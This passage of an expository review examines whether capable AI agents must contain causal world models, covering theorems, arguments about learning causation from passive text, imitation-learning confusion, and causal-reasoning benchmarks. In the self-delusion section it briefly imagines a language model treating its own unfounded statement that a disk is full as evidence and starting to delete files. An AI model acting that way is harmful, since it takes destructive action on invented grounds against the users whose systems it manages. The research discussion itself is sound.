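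If the rules of the world change over time, applying the method once reveals only the effects between two consecutive steps. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, a farm's irrigation system does nothing for soil that the rainy season has already soaked. An observer who looked only at two rainy days would find that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture, which is false in the dry season. The observer can avoid this error by including the date in the state or by repeating the method for other pairs of days, but the agent then has to choose perfectly in those cases too. The workshop proof also covers only agents that choose perfectly under every intervention, though Ceriscioli and Mohan said they were working on a version for agents with some regret.

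### Pursuing many goals in one world

Improvising often means pursuing a new goal in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues study this case by keeping the environment fixed and varying the goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that the transition probabilities never change.

A goal in the theorem is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and alert her. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ reaches a goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's probability. If the best possible agent would reach some goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 reaches it at least 54% of the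 time.

Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can estimate every transition probability P from the choices of an agent whose failure rate is at most δ on all goals up to depth n. The error in her estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent with δ = 0.1, this gives:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0.053 |
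| 0.01 | 51 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 881 | 0.005 |

The agent's model must become more accurate as its goals get longer. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have learned a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. For that agent, at a goal depth of 451, the error bound for P = 0.5 is again 0.105.

For rare outcomes, the possible error can be large relative to their probability. At a depth of 51, the possible error for an outcome with probability 0.01 is about twice that probability, so the agent may treat the outcome as though it never happens. The bound falls to half the true probability only at a depth of 881. This limits what the theorem implies about dangerous improvisation. A surgeon's makeshift clamp that slips once in a hundred uses is a serious problem, but an agent could meet the theorem's conditions at moderate depths without having learned that the clamp ever slips.

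### How the goals reveal the probabilities

This proof also relies on a choice that flips. Suppose that restarting a broken server works 90% of the time, and an observer wants to recover this figure. She asks the agent to press a green or a red button and then restart the server after each of 25 separate breakdowns. The agent reaches its goal if it pressed green and at most k restarts succeed, or if it pressed red and more than k succeed. It can't influence how many restarts succeed, so its best policy is to press the button for whichever result is more likely.

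The better choice changes from red to green as k increases. The chance of more than 22 successes is 54% and the chance of more than 23 is 27%, so the best agent switches to green at k = 23. The observer divides 23 by 25 to get an estimate of 0.92. Each of the 25 attempts adds two sub-goals, reaching a broken server and seeing the required result, and the button adds one more, so the whole goal has a depth of 51.

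The observer needs only a small family of goals like this one, so the agent doesn't have to be good at everything. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the theorem's conditions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guaranteed bound useless. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This gives some support to the idea that imperfect agents carry approximate models, although the environment was very small.

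An agent needs to know much less to reach goals that take a single step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for all such goals even though its choices place no limits on the transition probabilities. If pushing a door is more likely to open it than pulling, an agent that wants the door open immediately should push, whether pushing works 90% of the time or 20%. An improviser that needs only one action still has to rank its options by how likely they are to work, which is a modest kind of causal knowledge, but it doesn't need a world model in the strict sense.

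Pursuing long goals in one environment also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to changed environments. A transition function can leave open which of two variables affects the other, as with the server's temperature and error count, and only an agent that has to cope with interventions needs to know which. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

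### Randomness and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the full state of its world. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions but added some restrictions.

An observer learns less from an agent that randomises. If the agent tosses a coin between the red and green buttons, it will reach its goal at least half as often as the best possible agent, whatever the true probabilities are, and the observer will learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. Even then, the guarantee is weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, his formula gives a maximum error of about 0.19 instead of 0.105 at a depth of 51, and about 0.08 instead of 0.053 at a depth of 201.

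Cifuentes proved that an observer can recover the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can reach a goal without realising it. The agent also has unlimited time, so it can wander at random until it reaches the right state. Its only informed choice is the first one, such as which button to press, and to make that choice well it has to know which result is more likely.

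Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent can observe. In a world where everything looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the agent doesn't need to know them. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Both points matter for improvisers, who usually judge their success by what they can see and rarely have unlimited time. His theorem makes it implausible that hidden information or randomness alone would let an agent avoid learning about its world, but it gives little indication of how much an agent in an ordinary, partly hidden setting has to learn.

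Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The observer can ask the agent to choose between seeing an outcome once and seeing it fail to occur s times in a row. If the outcome has a probability of 0.1, the best agent prefers the run of failures up to s = 21 and the single occurrence from s = 22 onwards. The switch shows that the probability is between about 0.099 and 0.103. For agents that don't randomise, the error with these goals falls faster with depth than the original bound does. An agent's choices therefore reveal a world model at a much lower level of general ability than Richens and colleagues first assumed.

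### Objects that were not on the list

Improvisation often involves something the agent has never dealt with. Richens and Everitt say that adding variables to an environment is not naturally an intervention, because an intervention changes the value or behaviour of an existing variable. So their theorem doesn't cover the arrival of an unknown object. The later theorems also assume a fixed set of states or variables and a fixed set of actions. They don't explain how Sarathy and Scheutz's robot could come to represent "covered" or discover that it can push.

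Richens and Everitt reply that they require the agent to cope at least with interventions, but never assumed that all changes are interventions. An agent that handles both unknown objects and ordinary interventions must still have a causal model of the variables it started with. This is correct, but it leaves open what the agent needs to handle the unknown objects, which is the part that matters for improvisation.

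The seriousness of this gap depends on how one describes the object. If an engine block is a new variable, the theorem doesn't apply to it. But if the agent's environment already includes the weight, hardness and shape of whatever it is holding, an engine block is a new combination of familiar values, and putting one in the agent's hand is an ordinary intervention on those variables. An agent that does well with every such combination must know how weight, hardness and shape affect what happens to a coconut. So the 2024 theorem, with the extension to acts that change the world, can apply to unfamiliar objects with familiar properties, but not when the property itself is new to the agent.

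### A model that the agent may not use

The agent that bets on the server could be a lookup table with the right bet for every announcement. The engineer would get 0.7 from the table's bets just as she would from an agent that reasoned about fans, even though the table doesn't contain the number 0.7.

The difference matters when the goal changes. Suppose somebody asks whether a contract covering fan repairs is worth its price. The engineer can use the model she recovered, which shows that the fan is stopped a quarter of the time. The agent relies on a table that contains only bets on temperature, which doesn't help it answer. Richens and Everitt suggest that causal models could explain how narrow training leads to broad competence, since the same model can be used for any other objective in the same environment without new data. That explanation works only if the agent can use its model for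 new goals, and they have not proved that it can.

A capable agent probably would not be a lookup table, because the table would have to be too large. A variable with two values allows four local interventions: leave it alone, reverse it, or fix it at either value. With 20 such variables there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, not counting mixtures of them. No practical agent could learn or store the right choice for each one separately, so it must have some compact way to produce its choices, and a causal model is an obvious candidate. This argument makes it likely, but not certain, that the agent uses something like a causal model, and it is weak for small environments.

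Richens and colleagues accept this limitation, but they also question the usual test of whether a neural network uses a model, which is to alter its internal representations and watch its behaviour. They argue that expecting an agent to respond sensibly to such alterations comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model, so the test risks being circular. This objection seems too strict. Researchers who run the test don't have to assume that the behaviour will change in the right way, because they can see whether it does, and a network could easily fail. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment of this kind on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello.

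### From competence to model, and not the other way

According to all of these theorems, an agent that is competent enough must have learned a model. They don't show that any existing system is competent enough. Nobody can test a language-model agent under every local intervention on the environments where people use it, and an agent that copes with a hundred changes may fail on the next. Anyone using these proofs to claim that such an agent has a causal model would first need experimental evidence that it is robust.

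The theorems are safer to use in the other direction. An agent that had no way of learning some causal fact can't be reliable when a change makes that fact matter. Richens and Everitt stress that rewarding an agent for robustness gives it an incentive to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that its training data make this possible.

Suppose an agent has only past records of the fan and the temperature. The fan was stopped a quarter of the time, the server was hot a quarter of the time, and the server was hot 70% of the time when the fan was stopped. These figures are equally consistent with stopped fans causing heat and with heat stopping fans. If somebody now stops the fan, the chance of heat is 0.7 in the first case, so the agent should bet on hot, but it is still 0.25 in the second, so the agent should bet on normal. The agent can't work out which bet to make, however much of this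 data it has, without some further assumption.

An improviser may be able to get the missing information while it acts. For an agent that receives new data after each change, Richens and Everitt's theorem implies only that the old and new data together must determine the causal model. An agent can tell the two worlds apart by stopping the fan itself and checking the temperature a few times. Richens and colleagues also accept that in worlds too complex to model in advance, agents will have to learn some things as they act. An agent that must succeed on its first attempt can't learn this way, so what it knows about causes must come from its training.

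## Whether causal knowledge can be learned from passive data

A language model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in text that people wrote. For the model, this text is passive data, meaning records of what others did and what followed, in which the learner chose none of the actions. Some researchers argue that no learner can get causal knowledge from such data, however much of it there is. If they are right, a language model with no other training lacks the causal knowledge that an improviser needs on a first attempt.

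### What observations leave open

The mathematical basis for this view is the causal hierarchy theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level of Pearl's hierarchy almost never settle questions on a higher level. For the step from observing to intervening, this holds without exception, because whatever the true causal model is, some other model produces exactly the same observations but different results when somebody intervenes.

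Their example has a drug that half of all patients take. Half of the patients recover, and the records show no link between the two. The same records fit two different worlds:

| Share of patients | Took the drug | Recovered | Would recover with the drug, world 1 | Would recover with the drug, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | no | no | no | yes |
| 1/4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/4 | yes | no | no | no |
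| 1/4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Recovery if everyone takes it** | | | **1/2** | **3/4** |

The drug does nothing in world 1, but in world 2 it would have cured the quarter of patients who went without it and did not recover. A doctor cannot learn which world she is in from any number of records, but she could find out by giving the drug to everyone.

A bigger network does not remove the limits set by the hierarchy theorem. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) proves that neural networks can represent any structural causal model on all three levels, but that the theorem still applies to them.

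The theorem assumes that the learner has only observations. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, because much of their field consists of finding assumptions that make causal conclusions possible. For example, an engineer who knows that severity is the only common cause of restarts and recovery can estimate the effect of restarts on recovery from logs alone, provided they record severity.

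The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell draws a stronger conclusion in *Free Agents* (2023). If Y always follows X, he argues, the only way to know that X causes Y is to prevent X and see whether Y still happens. He infers that general intelligence will not arise in systems that only receive data, and that an intelligent system will have to act, as a robot or in a simulated environment. But his argument shows only that somebody has to intervene. The learner can rely on other people's interventions, as most people who know that penicillin kills bacteria do.

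### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that text offers a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem, but they don't think that using it amounts to understanding. Someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many cities and mountain ranges, or by reading the Wikipedia article. A language model does the second, and it treats the sentence as one more string of words to predict.

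They make this precise with a meta causal model. One model is "meta" to another if observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. Someone who reads a text attributing both to national wealth has only observed the text, but can learn from it that handing out chocolate will not produce laureates.

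Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error. They concede that it is probably infeasible to identify where the causal facts in the training data came from, or to show that repeating them was optimal. They instead tested whether models gave correct answers. The older models often failed, which shows that those models were unreliable, but not that they were repeating training data when they answered correctly.

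It is also unclear what counts as reciting. If a model infers that a porcupine would burst a balloon from the facts that needles burst balloons and that porcupines have sharp quills, it has done more than repeat a sentence, even though it learned both facts from text. An improviser needs to combine facts this way, and experiments are needed to determine whether language models can.

People also learn causes from other people's words. Lange and Kording point out that a trusted teacher's description can be just as useful as a demonstration. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) explains that this can work for language models because the writers of scientific text understood real causal structure, so the patterns in their text follow it. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) argues that language models also infer causal structure in text by "variational induction", which looks for what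 makes a difference as circumstances vary. However, a factor that affects the next word does not always have a corresponding effect in the world. The causal structure in text matches the world only as far as the writers were right, which Zečević and colleagues note is not guaranteed.

### A proof with narrow assumptions

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) say they have proved that the usual training methods cannot teach a language model to identify causal structure reliably. In their task, a model reads a description of which variables correlate and which are independent, then judges whether a causal claim follows. Two descriptions hundreds of words long may differ in only a few words but require opposite answers.

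The proof treats the model as scoring answers with a fixed measure of similarity between texts. If two texts have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, their scores can differ by at most

Bκ√(2δ)

κ limits the size of a text's internal representation, and B limits how heavily the model can weight its features. If Bκ is 10, reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the maximum difference from 1.41 to 0.14. As causal graphs grow, δ shrinks towards zero, so the model can't separate right answers from wrong ones unless B grows without limit.

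This bound applies to networks in the "lazy" regime, in which training hardly changes the network's internal features. Roy and Parbhoo apply it to supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and learning from examples in the prompt, but not to reinforcement learning. If training reshapes the features, as it often does in large networks, two texts that began as near neighbours can end up far apart, and the bound no longer applies.

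The inequality isn't specific to causes, either. It would also apply to two long contracts that differ by one "not". The paper's main example also conflates two problems. A chain, A → B → C, and a fork, A ← B → C, produce the same pattern of correlations and independence. Roy and Parbhoo say in one place that the descriptions of the two graphs are identical and in another that they contain the information needed to tell the graphs apart. If the descriptions are identical, then by the hierarchy theorem no method can use them to choose between the graphs, however it was trained.

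Their proposed workaround undercuts the broader claim. A separate program queries the language model about interventions, such as whether C would change if somebody set A, and uses the answers to narrow down the possible graphs, but nobody actually sets A. The method's guarantee requires the model to answer such questions correctly more than half the time, so it presupposes that the model already has some information about the effects of interventions. The method beat fine-tuned models on a new benchmark with up to 24 variables, but the correct answer there is always "no", so a program could score 100% by giving that answer every time.

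### Mistaking one's own choice for an expert's

A different problem arises when a system trained on records of an expert starts to act for itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert will learn that the opened box always contains the prize, which is correct as long as the expert is the one opening it.

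Suppose the model now has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. Its belief should have stayed at 50%, because a random choice carries no information about the boxes:

P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1

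P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The prize's location was a confounder because it determined both which box the expert opened and what was inside. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error self-delusion. They also had a model imitate an expert who knew which of five slot machines was best. When the model treated its own choices as the expert's, it settled on a worse machine in two of three runs, in one of them playing it in 19 of 20 rounds. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines and had mostly settled on the best one by the end of each run.

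Language models can make the same error. For example, a model might be trained on support transcripts written by engineers who could see a dashboard. When an engineer writes "the disk is full", she has usually just seen that it is. The model has no dashboard, but it may write the same sentence, treat its own words as evidence, and start deleting files.

The error doesn't arise if the learner can see everything that influenced the expert's choices, and Ortega and colleagues think it may do little harm in many practical uses. To avoid it in other cases, the learner has to treat its own actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues show how to train it to do so, but their method needs a teacher who responds during training, so recordings alone aren't enough.

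de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, had already described a related failure, in which the imitator sees too much. A network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps out. If somebody covers the dashboard, the same network learns to watch the road. In a driving simulation that they cite, a network that also saw the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

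*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes this kind of failure as a persistent risk. Some recent robot systems, for example, base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Consulting an expert throughout training is a general remedy, but a demanding one. Without it, each case has so far needed its own fix.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

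The main reply to these arguments is that passive data can contain interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. The internet also contains many posts by people describing how they changed a setting and a program stopped crashing.

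Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to experiment only from recordings of an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph. The expert set each variable in turn, watched what happened to the others, and then chose the best action for maximizing a particular variable. The agent was trained only to predict the expert's actions.

In the training graphs D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through common causes. In the test graphs E depended most strongly on D, or on another variable acting through D. An agent that had memorised which variables affected E in training would not have manipulated D. The trained agents earned close to the highest possible reward. Their choices matched the optimal ones more closely than those of any of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever had given E its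 highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables and a cue showing which five were relevant, agents also experimented correctly on sets of variables they had never seen the expert test.

These agents could avoid the mistake with the boxes because the expert worked out each graph only from experiments that the recordings showed in full.

Explanations mattered more in a second set of tasks, where objects differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features determined which object earned a reward, and the agent could alter objects to find out which one. During training, the agent also had to predict short explanations, for example that shape determined the reward. Agents trained without predicting explanations learned and generalised less well.

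Explanations helped even when the recordings alone could not show which feature determined the reward. In one experiment, the rewarded object stood out in colour, shape and texture all at once. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unusual shape when a different object stood out in each feature. Lampinen and colleagues also gave four worked examples to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. The hidden feature in the examples was always one of the same two. The model could then solve tasks that depended on the third, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

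Lampinen and colleagues stress that their graphs were small and had no loops, that their agents could perform only a few kinds of experiment, and that confounding remains a problem for passive learners. They expect agents to do better if they also learn by acting.

These results are consistent with the hierarchy theorem. The agents learned from recordings how to look for causes, but they set variables themselves to discover that D affects E. A follow-up experiment confirmed that observing at test time was not enough.

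Text also mixes reports of interventions with reports of correlations, and a model may rely on the wrong kind. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested small language models on 50 artificial worlds in which raising X raises Y, but a hidden cause makes them vary in opposite directions. A model saw four records from a world and predicted Y for various settings of X. When all four records came from interventions on X, it got the direction right in 41 worlds. A model trained and tested with two interventions and two ordinary observations per world got it right in only 18 and reversed it in 19. When Xun removed the observations from this second model's input, it was right in seven of the nine worlds tested. It had learned to use interventions, but the observations interfered with its predictions. The problem persisted in a model with nearly a billion parameters, which is still small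 by current standards.

### Learning by acting

Language-model agents now usually also go through reinforcement learning, so not all of their data are passive. The agent acts, observes the result and adjusts. Because its choices depend only on what it can observe, no hidden cause influences both the action and the result in the way the prize's location did. Reinforcement learning methods also treat the agent's actions as coming from outside the model of the environment, which Ortega and colleagues note is the correct way to avoid self-delusion.

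*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration that a small network with memory but no built-in notion of cause could learn to choose informative interventions and use the results. In every episode, the network faced a new graph of five variables, one of them hidden. It had four steps in which it could set a visible variable to 5 and see what changed. The task then set one visible variable to −5, and the network was rewarded with the value of the visible variable it picked. On average, a random pick earns −1.25, and a pick that only avoids the variable at −5 earns 0. To do better, the network had to know which variables the change would push up. It could do this even on graphs unlike any in its training.

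An agent can learn this way only about things its actions affect. A coding agent that edits a file and runs the tests gets interventional data about software. A model rewarded for solving mathematics problems learns which answers earn rewards, but not whether tape sticks to wet wool. The same limit applies to training on written causal problems. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports an average score of 85.7% on reworded problems after reinforcement learning, but the model changes nothing in the situations the problems describe.

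Reinforcement learning may also depend heavily on what the model learned passively. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that, in experiments on mathematics, reinforcement learning mostly selected and refined ways of reasoning that the model had learned in its initial training, and that no new ones appeared. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains on artificial reasoning tasks only when the initial training had taught the basic steps. Both results concern reasoning problems, so they do not rule out that an agent could learn new causal facts by acting in an unfamiliar environment.

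### The impossibility claim that survives

Passive training does not rule out causal knowledge in general, because text can report and explain interventions. But if a learner has only observations that bear on a particular causal question, and nothing else it knows rules out the competing answers, it cannot settle the question without intervening or hearing from someone who has.

Suppose a language-model agent takes over the company's servers, and the logs do not record severity. The agent may have read that operators tend to restart servers with minor faults, and so distrust the 74% recovery rate after restarts, but it still wouldn't know the right figure. Of the 1,000 faulty servers, 370 recovered after a restart and 130 did not. The agent can't tell from the logs what a restart would have done for the other 500. Restarting every server would give a recovery rate of 37% if it helped none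 of those 500, and 87% if it helped all of them. By the same reasoning, the rate if nobody restarts any server could be anything from 13% to 63%.

An agent with many servers can narrow this down by tossing a coin to decide whether to restart each one, then comparing how many recover with and without a restart. An agent with only one server and one chance has to rely on what it has read about similar machines.

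## Written tests of causal reasoning

If language models are only "causal parrots", as Zečević and colleagues suspect, they should fail on causal questions whose answers were not in their training data. Written tests are the easiest way to check this, but they don't show whether a model would use its answers when it acts.

### One item at each level

Most test items give some information and then ask a question about it. In formal tests, the information is a causal graph with probabilities or a list of which variables correlate, and a program calculates the right answer. In other tests, it is a passage of prose, and people judge which answer the passage supports.

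The table shows an item of each kind at each of Pearl's three levels. The server items use the earlier figures and assume that a restart makes no difference to any server. The medical items simplify *METER*'s illustration of its benchmark (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A clot has blocked one of a patient's coronary arteries, causing a shortage of blood to the heart. According to the passage, a procedure called PCI reopens blocked arteries, and heart muscle died over the four hours the blockage went untreated.

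| Level | Item based on a graph | Item based on a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Did restarted servers recover more often than the others? Yes, 74% against 26%. | What caused the shortage of blood? The blocked artery. |
| Doing | Would more servers recover if somebody restarted all of them? No, 50% would either way. | What will happen if doctors perform PCI? Blood flow will return. |
| Imagining | A restarted server recovered. Would it have recovered without the restart? Yes. | Would less muscle have died if doctors had found the clot at the first screening? Yes. |

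The two columns test different skills. Pearl's lowest level covers associations, such as the one between restarts and recovery, but METER's lowest level tests whether a model can identify a cause stated in the passage. At the middle level, a reader who has been told what PCI does doesn't need to account for confounders. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), also warns that "intervention" has a looser meaning in tests of this kind than in causal inference. A model could do well on such passages and still mistake the association between restarts and recovery for evidence that restarts help.

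### From familiar pairs to unfamiliar cases

Early results depended heavily on the type of question. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT models were highly accurate on questions about familiar cause-and-effect pairs, such as whether altitude affects temperature or the reverse.

Two other benchmarks from the same period showed weaknesses in models' formal inference. In CLadder, a model is given a causal graph and some probabilities, then answers questions at all three levels. In Corr2Cause, it must determine whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations and independencies, the task that Roy and Parbhoo later studied. Training on Corr2Cause raised scores, but the trained models failed again when researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

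These results are compatible because many texts mention that it gets colder as you climb, but none states whether a particular claim about A, B and C follows from a newly generated list.

Models have since become much better at simple items of both kinds. Zhao and colleagues report that advanced models do very well on CRASS, a set of short counterfactual questions, though each question typically changes only one premise. For formal questions, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, let 17 models collect data from hidden causal systems, then asked them about probabilities and whether one variable affects another. Nine of the models answered at least 96% of these questions correctly in at least one set-up. Newer tests therefore use unfamiliar passages, larger systems or questions with no single right answer.

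### Where accuracy falls

METER contains 4,145 passages, each with one question at every level and five possible answers per question. Because all three questions concern the same passage, a fall in accuracy from one level to the next can't come from a harder text. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models scored as follows, in per cent:

| | Finding the stated cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
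|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 90.4 | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-Next, standard version | 89.6 | 75.1 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |

The newest models here, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, already have successors, so the pattern is more informative than the exact scores. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, scored higher than standard models at every level, but most of them lost about as much accuracy between the lowest and highest levels. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lose less accuracy at the higher levels, but their figures only partly support this. Qwen3-Next lost 20 points in its reasoning version and 25 in its standard version. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each lost between 20 and 21 points, and so did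 GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, the standard models from the same two companies.

Model size affected performance on counterfactual questions much more than it affected finding stated causes. Versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters both found about 87% of stated causes, but the smaller one answered 43% of the counterfactual questions correctly and the larger one 61%.

The models also made different mistakes at different levels. When Gemini 3 Flash picked the wrong cause, it most often chose a true but irrelevant detail, such as the street where a car crashed rather than its brake failure. On counterfactual questions, half of its errors were statements that the passage did not support. Marking the relevant parts of the passage raised accuracy by 3 points at the lowest level and 4.6 at the highest.

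Part of the fall in scores comes from reading rather than causal inference, because the passage contains the right answer at the lowest level, while a model has to work it out at the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions and the higher-level answers, which people then edited, so a few official answers may be debatable. The human scores suggest there aren't many.

METER penalises a model for going beyond the passage, but improvising often requires outside knowledge. Ignoring the facts at hand is still a serious fault in an improviser. For example, a model that recommends duct tape for removing lint from a coat, after reading that the coat is wet, is applying correct general knowledge to a case where it doesn't work.

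Multiple-choice questions list the possible consequences, so they can't show whether a model could have worked them out itself. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Another model, GPT-5.4, broke each answer into causal steps and checked whether the answer supported each one. It also marked the answer against a list of points a good explanation should cover, and the final score averages the two results. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 59.1, while the other four scored between 52 and 56.

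Wang and colleagues then classified the faults in answers that scored below 60. The most common fault in every model was a missing causal link, which affected 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and between 60% and 70% of the other models'. An answer with this fault might say that people would take fewer taxis without smartphones, but never mention ride-hailing apps. Some weak answers also slipped back into describing the real world. For example, an answer about a world without smartphones might later describe people checking maps on them. This fault appeared in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30% to 39% of the other models'.

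The scores measure whether an explanation is coherent, and a coherent explanation can be false. GPT-5.4's marks agreed fairly well with people's, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.94 between human markers. A model may also know a step that it leaves out of its explanation. Omitting a step matters more in a plan. Someone who proposes to crack a coconut on an engine block without saying how to hold the coconut steady may not discover the problem until it rolls away.

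### Training on invented systems

Researchers can also ask whether causal reasoning improves with practice. Practice requires many questions with known answers, but researchers can rarely observe what would have happened otherwise. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) therefore have language models write small causal systems as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program with a variable changed gives the right answer to an intervention question.

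Counterfactual questions take one more step than intervention questions about a new run, because the model has to infer a hidden input from an earlier run. Suppose B equals A plus a hidden input, and one run produced A = 4 and B = 7. To say what B would have been in that run if A had been 10, a model has to infer that the hidden input was 3, keep it fixed, and calculate 10 + 3 = 13.

Astorga and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on systems whose variables had meaningless four-letter names. They had the model attempt each question, then trained it further on its solutions that gave the right answer. They started with systems of two variables and worked up to systems of eight. This worked better than training on the same number of questions about only the smallest or only the largest systems.

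Training raised accuracy from 14.7% to 39.2% on new systems with invented names. About half of this gain transferred to medical systems, which the model had never seen in training, where accuracy rose from 18.3% to 31.1%. The trained model also improved on medical systems described in prose and on problems that other researchers had built. A Llama model of similar size improved similarly. But Qwen3-4B, a newer and slightly larger model without this training, scored 39.6% on the medical systems, and GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%.

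GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% on the systems with invented names. This understates how often it got individual variables right, because an answer counts only if every variable is correct. A model that got each of ten variables right 90% of the time, independently, would give a fully correct answer only 35% of the time. The low scores may therefore come from slips in long calculations as much as from confusion about causes.

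The questions also give the model the complete rules of the system, so it practises working out consequences, not discovering what affects what. Someone improvising with an unfamiliar machine doesn't have such rules. Astorga and colleagues tested transfer only on other written questions, so their results don't show whether a model trained this way would choose better actions.

### Memory, guesswork and invented names

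Benchmark items often end up on the internet and then in training data, so a model may have memorized the answers. To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues asked three advanced models about each candidate pair of events for METER without showing them the passage, and kept only pairs for which none of the three identified a causal link. Together with other checks, this removed over 90% of the initial pool. But they filtered the pairs before anyone had written the questions, so a model might still be able to pick the right answer to a finished question just by comparing the five options.

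Testers can measure guessing directly by withholding the information needed to answer. When Chen and colleagues asked models the harder questions in ACED without any collected data, the models still got between 38% and 58% right, so a score of 80% on such questions is less impressive than it looks.

Invented names are a stronger control, because a model can't have learned from its training data that BELU affects MEVU. But they also prevent it from using ordinary knowledge, which a person in a strange kitchen would use. The cleanest comparison is to test a model on the same system twice, once with familiar names and once with invented ones. The size of any drop in its score would show how much it had relied on the familiar names. GPT-5.5's two scores in *CauSim* don't provide this comparison, because the medical and invented systems differ in more than their names.

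*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called double counterfactual consistency, which needs no answer key. A model answers a question, changes one premise and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. For example, it might say whether 6 is divisible by 2, answer again supposing that 6 is prime, then drop that supposition and answer once more. The model passes if its first and third answers agree, even if both are wrong.

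Six fairly small open models took this test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most were accurate more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the models had memorised the problems. On questions about short Python programs, the pattern was generally the reverse. Having each model try again until its answers agreed took about four attempts on average. This improved most models' accuracy on altered versions of the school problems, but on altered versions of the programs it helped only the Llama models.

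A model can pass this test with very poor causal reasoning. Nobody checks the middle answer, so a model that ignored both changes and repeated itself would pass every time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk when they use the check as a training reward, and suggest asking the three questions separately. The change to 6 is also a change to arithmetic, so it tests whether the model can reason from an odd premise, which isn't quite the same as knowing what causes what.

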